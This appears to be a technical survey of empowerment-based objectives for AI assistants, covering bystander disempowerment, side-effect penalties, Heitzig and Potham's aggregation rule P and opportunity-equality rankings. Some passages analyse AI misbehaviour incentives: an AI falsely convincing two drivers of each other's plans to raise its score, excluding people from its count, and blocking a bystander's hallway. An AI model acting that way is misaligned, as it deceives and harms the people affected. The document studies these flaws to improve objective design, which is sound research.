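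Comparing the present with the moment when the assistant arrived blames the assistant for changes it did not cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested a comparison of this kind in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and eating it is irreversible. An agent penalized for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so the customer cannot eat it. Similarly, if a bystander chose to walk into a dead end, an assistant that had to preserve their initial empowerment might stop them.

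Krakovna and colleagues favour restarting the comparison at each step, so that each action is compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing from that moment on. If the AI also projects the later effects of each action, it is penalised for pushing a box into the hallway but may get no credit for repairing the damage. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind could knock over a vase indoors. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and it receives the same penalty whether or not it closes the door behind it. An assistant penalised this way would have no reason to pull the box back out of the hallway. Counting gains as well as losses, as in the example with ten choices, would give it a reason.

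A bystander who was already trapped is a harder case, because the assistant did not trap them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing an action with a default action, and argues that no single default suits every case. For example, suppose a patient dies without treatment. A doctor who should have given the standard treatment but didn't has harmed the patient, because the doctor's default is to treat, while a passer-by with no duty of care has only failed to benefit them. By the same reasoning, a hospital robot whose job is to keep corridors clear harms a trapped patient by driving past, while a delivery robot that does the same may only be failing to help.

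In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) judge harm against a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In one of their examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so there is no harm. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher, and keeping the clubs would plausibly be a harm. Similarly, a patient might come to rely on a robot that clears the corridor every morning, even if nobody had given the robot that job.

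This approach also helps with the last row of the table. If the reference is an impartial assistant, then an impartial assistant can never disempower anyone, however much they lose. Beckers and colleagues object to default actions for a similar reason. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to the drug, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did the patient no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the sensible default in this case is no treatment, and by that comparison the doctor did harm the patient. Their reply suggests using two separate comparisons. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the assistant can identify what the bystander lost, and comparing it with what an impartial assistant would have done can help decide whether the loss was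 justified.

In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg studied how people judge such cases. Participants saw a grid much like Disempower-Grid, in which a blue figure could move boxes while a red one tried to reach a star in time. In two of the scenes, the blue figure deliberately blocked the way and the red one failed. Participants held the blue figure more responsible when the red one would have succeeded without it than when the red one would have failed anyway. Across the experiments, the model that best matched participants' judgments of responsibility combined the blue figure's intention with what would have happened in its absence.

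This fits the absent reference, but Wu and colleagues built absence into their model, and the result doesn't show how well another reference would have done. Intention may matter more for AI assistants. An assistant that blocks a hallway as a side effect of helping someone doesn't intend to hinder the bystander, so people might hold it less responsible than a malicious one, even though the bystander loses just as much.

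Even with a fixed reference, an average can hide losses. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some who would have survived untreated, about 10% of all patients.

Bystander disempowerment compares expected values, so it can also miss losses that are offset by gains. If an assistant adds 1 bit to a bystander's empowerment in half of all episodes and removes 1 bit in the other half, its average effect is zero and the formula shows no disempowerment. If the gains go to one patient and the losses to another, averaging over both would hide the fact that the second patient is always worse off.

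### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a conference abstract that preceded the full study, framed the problem around caregiving, where a device for one person is used in a home with family members and carers. It reported that extended versions of empowerment let an assistant empower one person without harming another, but the results of later experiments were less encouraging.

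Rewarding a machine for the empowerment of the people around it can work well when there is enough room. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a simulated robot to cross a space with five people in it, rewarding it both for reaching its destination and for keeping the people empowered. The people took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their own destinations, compared with 10.7 seconds around a robot that had learned to let people avoid it. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them and they walked as if it were not there, so by this measure the robot rewarded for empowerment did not slow them down.

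The robot also lost little time, arriving in 10.9 seconds compared with the rival's 10.6. Thirty volunteers who each steered one of the simulated people rated its behaviour as more social than that of the rival or the invisible robot. However, the robot had no user, so everyone in the crowd was a bystander, and it only had to give up a little of its own time to let people pass.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues credit *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) with the idea of adding up people's empowerment. But that paper uses "joint empowerment" for a different quantity, the influence that everyone's actions together have on the next state. A hall light with a switch at each end, and one person at each switch, shows the difference. If we treat the other person's switch as random when scoring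 each person, neither has any control over whether the light is on, so their scores add up to 0 bits. Together they control it completely, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit.

When training rewarded this group measure, teams of simulated agents succeeded in spreading out over three landmarks in 95.9% of episodes, compared with 80.5% when the same kind of training left it out. All the agents shared one reward, though, so there was no bystander to lose out. A group can also have a high score while one member has all the control, as when one person holds both light switches.

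Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested one assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and bystander's separate scores and another that maximized only the user's empowerment. They made 110 versions of a hand-designed grid, which had a hallway and boxes the assistant could push and pull, by moving the goals and the keys that people needed to reach them. The assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 versions, or about 96%, as high as the worst rate in the randomly generated layouts. The rate was this high because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, so nearly every version offered the same chance to block the same hallway. The 106 cases are therefore closer to one result repeated many times than to 106 separate findings. In the four exceptions, the goal stood in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there.

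When its objective was the sum, the assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the other 48%. An appendix to the first version gives the counts as 51 and 55, which would reverse the percentages. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended only about 2% higher than with a random assistant. The researchers had sorted the layouts by whether the bystander gained before testing each group, so a significant gain in the first group is not surprising. Across all the layouts, the bystander had significantly more empowerment than with the assistant that served only the user, which is more convincing evidence.

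When the assistant served both people, users across the 106 layouts reached their goals significantly less often than with an assistant devoted to them, while bystanders reached theirs significantly more often. In the original grid, at least, both still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers doubted that an assistant which gave up so much of its user's reward was really assisting. In the newer version, they accept that such an assistant may be better aligned with the values of society as a whole, and say that the answer depends on whose interests it should serve. They also point out a practical obstacle: the assistant must know what each bystander is able to do. A robot may know this about its user but will often know very little about a stranger in the corridor.

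Adding the two scores does not rule out disempowerment either. The sum counts a bit equally whoever has it, so an assistant that maximizes the sum would take 1 bit from the bystander to give the user 1.1, even if that were the bystander's only bit.

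## Rules for adding up options across people

Adding up bits is one aggregation rule, a formula that turns everyone's option scores into one score for the group. Under some other rules, an assistant would not take away a bystander's only bit.

### One example, four rules

Suppose Ana can attain 2 outcomes and Ben can attain 8, all with certainty. The AI can do one of three things: raise Ana's total to 4, raise Ben's to 16, or raise Ben's to 32.

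The simplest rule adds up the number of options each person has. Another adds up their bits, which are the base-2 logarithms of those numbers. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers, so this sum ranks option profiles in the same order as the product of the counts. Fair-division researchers call this product Nash welfare.

Leximin ranks distributions by comparing the worst-off person in each, then the second worst-off, and so on until there is a difference. It does not give them scores.

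Heitzig and Potham propose a fourth rule:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

I₁, I₂ and so on are each person's individual power in bits. The exponent ξ (xi) is a positive number that controls how strongly the rule favours people with little power. Each person adds a penalty of 2^(−ξI), which shrinks as their power grows, and a smaller total penalty means a higher P. When ξ is 1 and all options are certain, a person's penalty is 1 divided by their number of options. Ana's penalty is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/8, so the total is 0.625 and P is about 0.68.

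| What the AI does | Ana, Ben | Sum of counts | Sum of bits | P (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 8 | 10 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Raises Ana to 4 | 4, 8 | 12 | 5 | 1.42 |
| Raises Ben to 16 | 2, 16 | 18 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Raises Ben to 32 | 2, 32 | 34 | 6 | 0.91 |

An AI that maximizes either sum would raise Ben to 32 options, while one that follows leximin or maximizes P would help Ana. As long as Ana has only two options, her penalty alone is 1/2, so P stays below 1 however many options Ben gets. Giving Ana just one more option would bring P to 1.13.

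As long as ξ is below about 0.41, P is highest when Ben gets 32 options. P's ranking of profiles approaches that of the sum of bits as ξ approaches 0, and that of leximin as ξ grows. At ξ = 1, P ranks groups of the same size by the harmonic mean of their option counts, while the sum of counts ranks them by the ordinary average and the sum of bits by the geometric mean.

The rules also differ in how much the AI may take from Ben. Suppose it can give Ana a third option only by removing some of Ben's eight. Under the sum of counts this is never an improvement, because removing even one of his options cancels her gain. Under the sum of bits the AI could remove up to two, because 3 × 6 is more than 2 × 8. Under P with ξ = 1 it could remove up to four, and under leximin up to five, which would leave both people with three. So under P, the AI should take half of Ben's options to give Ana one more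 if it has no way to help her that takes fewer, and it is far from obvious that this is right.

### The axioms behind P

P follows from a list of conditions that Heitzig and Potham think a group score should meet. The first is individualism, which requires P to depend only on each person's individual power. This excludes anything people can do only together, such as controlling a hall light when each person has one of its two switches. As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham suggest scoring the power of groups as well.

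Anonymity requires P to stay the same if Ana and Ben swap scores. It prevents designers from giving extra weight to a paying customer, for example.

P must also rise whenever one person gains power and nobody loses any. This excludes a rule based only on the worst-off person's power, because Ben's gains would not raise P under that rule.

Continuity requires that very small changes in people's power make only very small changes in P. Leximin fails this. Suppose Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 3. Leximin ranks this above both having 1 bit, but below both having 1.001 bits. A thousandth of a bit for Ana can therefore outweigh a loss of almost 2 bits for Ben.

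Under the independence condition, people whose power is the same in two situations make no difference to which situation ranks higher. Heitzig and Potham combine this condition with the earlier ones to apply a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. It shows that P must rank situations by a sum with one term for each person, all calculated with the same formula.

The disempowerment focus requires that an added person's term in P approach zero as their power grows without bound. Both simple sums fail this requirement because a sufficiently powerful person would dominate the total.

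Delay invariance requires that the ranking of any two situations stay the same when a slowdown reduces everyone's chances of attaining every goal by the same factor. In bits, such a slowdown subtracts the same amount from everyone, and only three kinds of formula keep their rankings when that happens. The first adds up positive powers of people's option counts, which includes the plain sum of counts. The second adds up bits. The third adds up negative powers of the counts, with a minus sign in front, and is the one that leads to P.

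Heitzig and Potham offer two ways to choose among these rules. One is the Pigou–Dalton condition, which requires the group score to improve when a fixed amount moves from a better-off to a worse-off person without reversing their ranks. If Ben gives Ana one bit, each has 2 bits, or four options. The sum of counts falls from 10 to 8 and the sum of bits stays at 4, so both fail the condition. P rises from 0.68 to 1, as the condition requires.

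The other is limited trade-off, which requires that when two people are equally powerful, there is some loss to one that no gain to the other could make up for. Both simple sums fail this too, because a large enough gain can offset any loss.

The proof needs neither Pigou–Dalton nor limited trade-off. The disempowerment focus already excludes the first two kinds of formula, because their terms grow without limit instead of approaching zero. So someone who objects to how strongly P favours the less powerful can't avoid it by rejecting only those two conditions.

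A final axiom makes P additive for one person's independent choices. It determines the logarithm outside the sum, which sets the unit but doesn't affect how P ranks situations at a given moment.

The implications of the Pigou–Dalton condition depend heavily on whether the "fixed amount" is measured in bits or in number of options. When Ben gives Ana one bit, he loses four options and she gains two, so the total falls by two. If the amount were measured in options instead, Ben would lose one and Ana would gain one, and the sum of bits would satisfy the condition. Someone could easily accept the condition for options but reject it for bits.

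Delay invariance is also disputable, because it excludes any rule with a minimum standard, such as bringing everyone up to 2 bits before helping anyone further. A general slowdown might push Ana below a decent minimum but leave Ben well above it, which seems a good reason to change priorities.

This axiom also fits poorly with Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state of the world satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals. A goal that already holds has a capability of exactly 1, which a slowdown can't reduce, so strictly speaking, the uniform reduction the axiom describes can never happen. The derivation works if the goals concern only final outcomes, as they do in several of the paper's examples.

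### How far P protects a person's last choice

Someone who loses their only bit has no choice left. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people with 1 bit each can make up for this loss, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

In the proof, each of the k + 1 people starts with a penalty of 2^(−ξ), so their total penalty is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 because k + 1 is at most 2^ξ. After the change, the person who lost their choice has 0 bits and therefore a penalty of 2⁰ = 1. The others still have penalties above zero, however powerful they have become, so the new total is more than 1 and P has fallen. The result also holds if the others start with more than 1 bit, because their initial penalties are then smaller and the AI has less to gain by helping them.

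At ξ = 1, the condition allows k to be 1. An AI that maximizes P would therefore never take a bystander's last bit to benefit one user who already has at least 1 bit, whether the user would gain 1.1 bits or 1,000. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their 2025 version for this reason.

This protection can fail when there are two other people. Suppose Ana and two others have two options each, so their penalties add up to 1.5. If the AI leaves Ana with one option and gives the other two five each, the penalties add up to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, and P rises. With a hundred others, a gain of about 0.015 bits each would outweigh Ana's loss.

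A larger ξ protects people against larger groups. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others who have 1 bit each requires a ξ of about 20. But at that value P behaves almost like leximin, and the AI would take five of Ben's eight options to give Ana a third one. Designers of a system with millions of users would therefore have to accept either weak protection for individuals or very large sacrifices by everyone else.

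Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, roughly the idea that everyone is entitled to decide at least some things for themselves. P captures this idea only in part, since we would not normally expect a person to lose such a right because a third person arrived.

### Exchange rates between people

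P allows most other losses if someone else gains enough. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham give two exchange rates for ξ = 1. When k is large and a person with k options loses one, another person with k options must gain two to make up for it. If the other person has 2k options, they must gain five.

These figures make the rule look stricter between people with equally many options than it is. The required gains are two and five because options come in whole numbers, but for large k the underlying rates are only slightly above one for one and four for one. The factor of four comes from the penalty of 1/k, which one more option reduces by about 1/k², so someone with twice as many options gets about a quarter of the benefit from each additional one.

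The rates are much steeper for people with few options. This table shows the smallest gain that would raise P after someone loses one option.

| Options before the loss | Gain needed by someone with the same number | Gain needed by someone with twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | No gain is enough |
| 2 | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

### When P favours giving everything to one person

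An AI often has a limited resource to divide, such as money or its own time. Heitzig and Potham consider two people in the same position, each of whom would have f(m) bits of power with an amount m of the resource. If each additional unit adds as many bits as the one before, or fewer, P is highest when the AI divides the resource equally. They suggest that money might add bits at a constant rate if people can use it to pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

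The same result holds in a more detailed model, where the world has many yes-or-no features and each goal requires some of them to come out a certain way. Whoever controls a feature decides it by tossing a coin, unless someone pays them one unit to choose a particular outcome. Power rises with money in a more complicated pattern in this model, but an equal split of the money is still best when the total is an even number of units.

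The result changes if small amounts do very little, as with a training course that is useful only to people who complete most of it. Suppose f(m) = m² and the AI has 1 unit to give. If it divides the unit equally between two people, each has 0.25 bits and the penalties add up to about 1.68. If it gives everything to one person, that person has 1 bit, the other has none, and the penalties add up to 1.5, so P is higher. If f(m) = m² + 0.1 log m instead, the best split gives one person about 14% and the other 86%.

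The amount available also matters. If f(m) = m² but the AI has 2 units, an equal split gives each person 1 bit and a total penalty of 1. Giving everything to one person raises the total to 1.06, so the equal split is now better. Raising ξ from 1 to 4 while keeping the total at 1 unit also makes the equal split better. P therefore favours concentration when the resource is scarce and people need a lot of it to benefit. It doesn't determine which of the two people should get the resource, because both choices have the same score.

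### Adding a person

One person with 3 bits has a P of 3. Two people with 3 bits each have a P of 2, because their penalties add up to 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. Adding the second person lowers the score, even though that person has plenty of options and the first person has lost nothing.

This happens whenever the added person's power is finite, whatever the value of ξ. Each person's term must rise with their power and approach zero as that power grows without limit, so it is negative at any finite level. The problem therefore comes from the disempowerment focus and the requirement that P rise with each person's power, not from the particular formula.

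When the group isn't fixed, an AI could raise P by changing who is counted. Suppose it controls the doors of a building and its model counts only the people inside. It could raise P from 2 to 3 by keeping the second person out. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids this problem because its group is fixed. Designers could also prevent it by continuing to count anyone the AI turns away. That is harder with people who might never be born, and an AI that influenced family policy would have a reason to favour a smaller population. Heitzig and Potham say only that, in very large contexts, problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise, as they do in welfare theory.

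The simple sums have the opposite problem. Adding anyone with at least 1 bit raises them, so ten people with 1 bit each have a higher sum of bits than three people with 3 bits each. If the penalties were averaged before taking the logarithm, two people with 3 bits each would get the same score as one person with 3 bits. But the AI could then raise the score by excluding people with little power. Excluding Ana, for instance, would raise it from 1.68 for her and Ben to 3 for Ben alone.

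Another repair is to give each person a fixed credit equal to the penalty for having, say, 1 bit of power. Adding someone would then improve the total if they had more than 1 bit and worsen it if they had less. This would require dropping the disempowerment focus, but it wouldn't change how the rule ranks situations with the same number of people. Someone would still have to decide how much power a new person must have for adding them to count as an improvement.

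### Does anonymity ignore need?

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 3 bits, but Ana is ill and none of her eight options is seeing a doctor. They count as equally well off under P only because individual power does not depend on which goals a person can attain. If the designers gave medical goals more weight in that measure, Ana would have a lower score, and an AI that maximizes P would give her priority without violating anonymity.

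Anonymity excludes claims that don't depend on how much power a person has. For example, the AI may have promised to help Ana, or a mistake it made last week may have left her with few options. Neither fact can affect P if her current power stays the same.

### Does independence ignore relative standing?

Independence means that an AI choosing between helping Ana and helping Ben can't consider how they compare with everyone else. If their neighbours all have eight options, Ana, with two, is the only person left behind. If the neighbours all have two, Ana is typical and Ben is unusually well off. P ranks helping Ana and helping Ben the same way in both cases. People who think that being left behind is bad in itself will probably want a rule that distinguishes the two cases.

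Part of a person's relative standing affects P through their individual power. Ana's chance of getting a job depends on what other applicants do, so if the AI trains Ben for the same job, her power may fall. The AI can include this loss in its calculation if it predicts the competition correctly.

Power over other people is harder to capture. P rises if Ben goes from 3 bits to 30 and nobody else loses anything at that moment, even if he could later use his new power to control Ana. A version of P that looks ahead would count her loss if the AI expected it to happen, but not if Ben was merely able to cause it. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence others' power, and suggest studying it with game theory and experiments.

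### When someone describes the options differently

One advantage of the sum of bits is that the AI only has to compare how much power different people would gain, not how much they have. Suppose the designers split each of Ana's two outcomes into four variants, so the AI records 8 options for her. Doubling her options would now give her 16, and the AI can still choose between doing that and raising Ben's to 32.

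Under the sum of bits, helping Ben is still better by 1 bit. Under P, the total penalty is now 1/16 + 1/8 = 0.1875 if the AI helps Ana and 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156, if it helps Ben, so an AI that maximizes P would switch from helping Ana to helping Ben. An AI that follows leximin would also switch, because the worst-off person has eight options in both cases and the second worst-off has more if the AI helps Ben.

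Rules that favour the worst-off depend on identifying who they are. This is a serious practical problem for P, because the largest penalty belongs to the person with the fewest recorded options, who may be a bystander the AI knows very little about.

### How the AI brings a distribution about

None of these rules depends on how people came to have the options they have. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, two people can each cooperate or defect. They could be two drivers at a narrow bridge, where cooperating means giving way. If only one gives way, that driver has a one-in-three chance of crossing in time, and the other is certain to. Each has a three-in-four chance if both give way and a one-in-six chance if both drive on.

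A driver who expects the other to drive on does better by giving way, so the AI can make both give way by convincing each, falsely, that the other will drive on. With ξ = 1 and a reliability exponent of 2, this deception raises P from about −3.3 to −1.8. It also raises the sum of bits and leaves the less fortunate driver better off, so replacing P with another of these rules wouldn't remove the incentive to deceive. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a separate penalty when people's beliefs about one another differ from the AI's own predictions.

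### Time and uncertainty

To compare whole futures, Heitzig and Potham extend the formula to long-term power, L:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

P₀ is the group's score now, P₁ its score at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. E is the average over possible futures. A larger η (eta) favours spreading power more evenly over time, and a larger ρ (rho) favours more predictable futures. For example, if only one moment matters and η and ρ are both 1, a guaranteed P of 2 is better than an equal chance of 1 or 3, because its average penalty is 0.25 rather than about 0.31. The axioms also allow formulas that favour uneven or uncertain futures, but Heitzig and Potham exclude these because they want the AI to avoid unevenness and uncertainty.

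The formula combines people's scores at each moment before combining the moments, so it gives the same result whether people take turns or the same person is always favoured. For example, in one two-week plan, Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 3 in both weeks. In another, they swap scores in the second week. Anonymity makes P the same every week in both plans, so L is the same too.

An appendix to the paper describes the reverse order, which first combines each person's scores over time and then combines the people. Without discounting, and with η and ρ set to 1, the two plans still score equally when ξ = 1. When ξ = 2, taking turns scores about 0.36 and always favouring Ben scores −0.09. Heitzig and Potham say they prefer their original order for pragmatic reasons. It gives a score for the whole population at each moment, which makes it easier to train an AI and to compare generations, and it resembles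 common practice in climate economics. They also note that the reverse order is more popular in welfare philosophy. For an AI that shares help among the same few people every week, the reverse order with ξ above 1 seems the better choice.

### What researchers have tested

Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in 2025 with a simulated robot and one simulated person in a small grid world. A locked door stood between the person and a goal that the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. With ξ set to 1 and only one person, P was that person's individual power, so the experiment could not test how the formula distributes options across people. The 2026 version is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to later work.

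In the closest experiment with more than one person to help, Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment in bits. They did not test P. Researchers could compare the two rules on the same grids by measuring how often each rule leaves the bystander with no choice, and how much the user loses when the bystander keeps some choice.

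## Equality between sets of options

The sum of bits, leximin and P all reduce each person's option set to a single number before comparing people, so they ignore which options each person has. Suppose women in one town can become nurses or teachers, while men can become doctors or lawyers. In another town, everyone can become a nurse or a doctor. Each person has two options in both towns, so all three rules rank the towns equally. Yet the first town does not seem to offer women and men equal opportunities.

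Since the 1990s, a small group of economists has looked for ways to rank option profiles by how equal they are. In most of this work, an option is either in a person's set or not, so the rankings don't account for reliability. The rankings still differ considerably, because equality can mean having as many options as other people or having the same ones.

### Having equally many options

Laurence Kranich proved in *Equitable opportunities* (1996) that, for two people, only one way of ranking pairs of option sets by equality satisfies certain axioms. Under that ranking, a pair is more equal the smaller the difference in size between its two sets.

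Kranich describes two conditions of this kind, anonymity and monotonicity, in a survey, *Equity and Economic Theory* (1995). Heitzig and Potham also require anonymity of P. Monotonicity requires that if Ben already has every option Ana has, giving him more makes the profile less equal. Two other conditions are standard in this literature. Independence of common expansions requires that giving both people the same new option leaves equality unchanged. Assimilation requires that equality also stay unchanged when Ana and Ben each lose an option the other lacks and gain the same new option.

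Under these four conditions, only the sizes of the sets matter. Suppose Ana has {a, b} and Ben has {c, d, e}. By assimilation, we can replace a and c with a shared option x, and b and d with a shared option y. Ana now has {x, y} and Ben has {x, y, e}. By independence of common expansions, we can remove x and y from both sets, so the only inequality left is Ben's extra option. We could have paired the options differently and left him with c or d instead, so it doesn't matter which option is left over. By monotonicity, smaller gaps then rank above larger ones.

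Kranich calls this result naive but says it shows that economists can study equality of opportunity with axioms. Under the ranking, two people with one option each are as equal as two people with a hundred each, and the town with separate careers for women and men is perfectly equal. An AI could close the gap between Ana and Ben by removing Ben's options as easily as by adding to Ana's, which invites the levelling-down objection to equality.

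Including more people can reverse a judgement about equality between two people. In *Equitable Opportunities in Economic Environments* (1995), Kranich points out that helping the better-off of two people may increase equality if it brings that person closer to a third. For example, suppose Ana has 2 options, Ben has 8 and their two neighbours have 20 each. The gaps between all six pairs add up to 66. If Ben gains one option, his gap with Ana grows by one but his gaps with the neighbours shrink by two in total, so the sum falls to 65. If the neighbours had only 2 options each, giving Ben one more would raise the sum from 18 to 21. Because of its independence condition, P can't distinguish these cases.

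### What counts as an equalising transfer?

Research on income inequality starts from the Pigou–Dalton condition, which says that transferring money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality if it doesn't reverse anyone's rank. The Lorenz comparison applies to two distributions with the same total. One is more equal than the other if its poorest person has at least as much, its poorest two together have at least as much, and so on, with at least one of these amounts being larger. For example, incomes of 4 and 6 are more equal than incomes of 2 and 8. A classic theorem shows that one distribution is at least as equal as another by the Lorenz comparison exactly when a series of Pigou–Dalton transfers could turn the other into it. Every inequality-averse measure of social welfare then ranks it at least as high.

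*The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality* (Ok and Kranich, 1995) looks for an equivalent theorem about options. In its version of a transfer, the worse-off person gains an option that the better-off person has, and the better-off person keeps it. If two people are equally well off but have different options, each gains one of the other's. These steps are called transfers only by analogy with money, since they copy options instead of moving them.

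Equality between sets of options suits an AI that provides copyable options, such as advice on appealing a parking fine. Every transfer of money to make people more equal leaves someone with less, but the AI can often equalise copyable options by giving them to people who lack them, without taking them from anyone else.

But we need a way to rank option sets before we can tell who should receive the copy, and most rankings cause trouble. Suppose everyone prefers a concert to the cinema and the cinema to the gym, and we rank sets by size, breaking ties by the best option. Ana can go only to the concert, while Ben can go to the cinema or the gym, so Ben is better off. If Ana gains the cinema as well, they have two options each, but hers include the concert, so she is now better off than Ben. Giving her the gym instead would also reverse their ranks, so neither step counts as equalising. No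 sequence of permitted steps can therefore lead to the obviously equal profile in which both people have all three options. Ok and Kranich call this a very troubling observation.

*On opportunity inequality measurement* (Ok, 1997) showed that it is essentially impossible to extend the transfer principle from incomes to option sets unless the sets are ranked by size alone. Anyone who rejects ranking by size because it counts a red train and a blue train as two options may therefore have a better measure of what each person has, but no satisfactory account of what it means to equalise it.

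### A Lorenz comparison for options

If the size of a person's option set determines who is better off, the income theorem has a close equivalent for two people, the main result of the published version (1998) of Ok and Kranich's paper. The two profiles being compared must contain the same options overall. One is more equal than the other if the better-off person has the same set in both and the worse-off person has gained options without catching up. It is also more equal if the two people end up with equally many options and neither has lost any. By the theorem, a profile is at least as equal as another in this sense exactly when a series of copying steps leads to it, and exactly when every inequality-averse score ranks it at least as high.

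Part of this holds by definition, since Ok and Kranich call a score inequality-averse only if it respects their Lorenz comparison. The converse is more informative, because it shows that all such scores rank one profile at least as high as another only if some series of copying steps connects the two.

The comparison leaves many pairs of profiles unranked. It can't rank {a} and {a, b} against {a} and {a, b, c}, although the second profile looks less equal, because the two profiles don't contain the same options overall. Income researchers handle different totals by comparing shares. If incomes are 1 and 10, the poorer person has about 9% of the total, and if they are 1 and 15, about 6%. Ok and Kranich found no equivalent way to rescale sets of options, so they added a condition that equality falls when the better-off person's set grows.

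This condition also lets the theory handle rival options. Suppose Ben has a parking space, a desk and a locker, and Ana has nothing. Moving the parking space to Ana is equivalent to copying it to her and then deleting it from Ben's set. Each step makes the profile more equal under the extended ranking, even though nobody could do the steps separately with a real parking space. The drawback is that deleting Ben's parking space counts as an improvement in equality even when Ana doesn't get it.

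These results cover only two people. For larger groups, Weymark's *Generalized Gini Indices of Equality of Opportunity* (2001) adapts the Pigou–Dalton condition to option profiles and uses it to derive rankings that weight people by their position from worst-off to best-off.

### Having the same options

In their working paper *Ranking Social Decisions Without Individual Preferences On The Basis Of Opportunities* (1995), Carmen Herrero, Iñigo Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Jorge Nieto first compared profiles by how many options everyone has in common, and used further criteria only to break ties. They developed the approach in *Ranking opportunity profiles on the basis of the common opportunities* (1998).

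Consider two profiles:

- Profile 1: {a, b, c} and {a, b}
- Profile 2: {c, d} and {e, f}

The sets differ in size by one option in profile 1 and are the same size in profile 2, so Kranich's ranking favours profile 2. People share two options in profile 1 and none in profile 2, so the ranking by shared options favours profile 1. The Lorenz comparison of Ok and Kranich doesn't rank the profiles, because they contain different options overall. The aggregation rules favour profile 1, but only because one person there has an extra option. If someone in profile 2 gained an option g, those rules would treat the two profiles as equal, although the people in profile 2 would still share no options.

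Shared options seem the better guide to basic services. If the letters stand for a clinic, a school, a pharmacy and so on, it matters that everyone can use the clinic. Having a post office that nobody else can use doesn't make up for being unable to get to a clinic. An assistant for a whole building would therefore have good reason to make sure everyone can reach the exits and the toilets before adding anything that only some people can use.

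Comparing the sizes of option sets works better for careers. If one person could become a carpenter or a nurse and another could become a pilot or a teacher, their opportunities can be fair without being identical. An assistant that maximized shared options might replace one person's place at a music school and another's carpentry apprenticeship with places for both on an accounting course. They would then share one option instead of none, but both might be worse off. However, similar sizes are not reassuring if the lists differ because people are excluded from some options, as in the town with separate careers.

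Arlegi Pérez and Nieto Vázquez (1998), in *Equality of opportunities*, studied rankings that use only the number of shared options and the difference in size between the sets. They showed that, under certain conditions, such a ranking must give one of these numbers strict priority when the two conflict. This rules out a compromise in which, say, one more shared option offsets a gap that is three options wider. If shared options come first, one more of them outweighs any gap, so a profile where Ana has 2 options and Ben has the same 2 and 100 more is better than one where both have the same single option.

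Counting only the options that everyone shares causes another problem in large groups. If 99 out of 100 residents can use the stairs, the stairs don't count, and helping the 98th or 99th resident use them doesn't change the score. *Ranking profiles of capability sets* (2008) addresses this by also considering the options available to at least k people, for every k from one to the whole group, so progress towards a fully shared option can count before the last person has it.

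An AI also needs to recognise when two people have the same option. In Heitzig and Potham's model, Ana seeing a doctor and Ben seeing a doctor are different goals, because they hold in different states of the world. If designers applied this literally, Ana and Ben would share hardly any options that matter to them. To count shared options, designers have to group such outcomes under descriptions like "seeing a doctor", and the result depends on how broad those descriptions are. For example, if they list every doctor separately, two people who can see different doctors don't count as sharing an option.

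### Two families of rankings

*On ranking opportunity distributions* (Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester, 2010) showed that most of these rankings belong to one of two families. In the first, one person counts as better off than another if they have more options. In the second, they must also have every option the other person has. By this stricter test, neither person in profile 2 is better off than the other, and that would still be true if one of them gained a hundred options that the other lacked.

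For three people, rankings in the size family use the score

S = n₃ + w₂n₂ + w₁n₁

where n₃ is the number of options of the person with the fewest, n₂ is the number for the person in the middle, and n₁ is the number for the person with the most. The weights must satisfy w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ 1, because an extra option must count at least as much for a worse-off person as for a better-off one. They must also add up to at least −1, so that giving everyone the same new option never lowers the score.

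| w₂ | w₁ | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | More options in total |
| 0 | 0 | More options for the person with the fewest |
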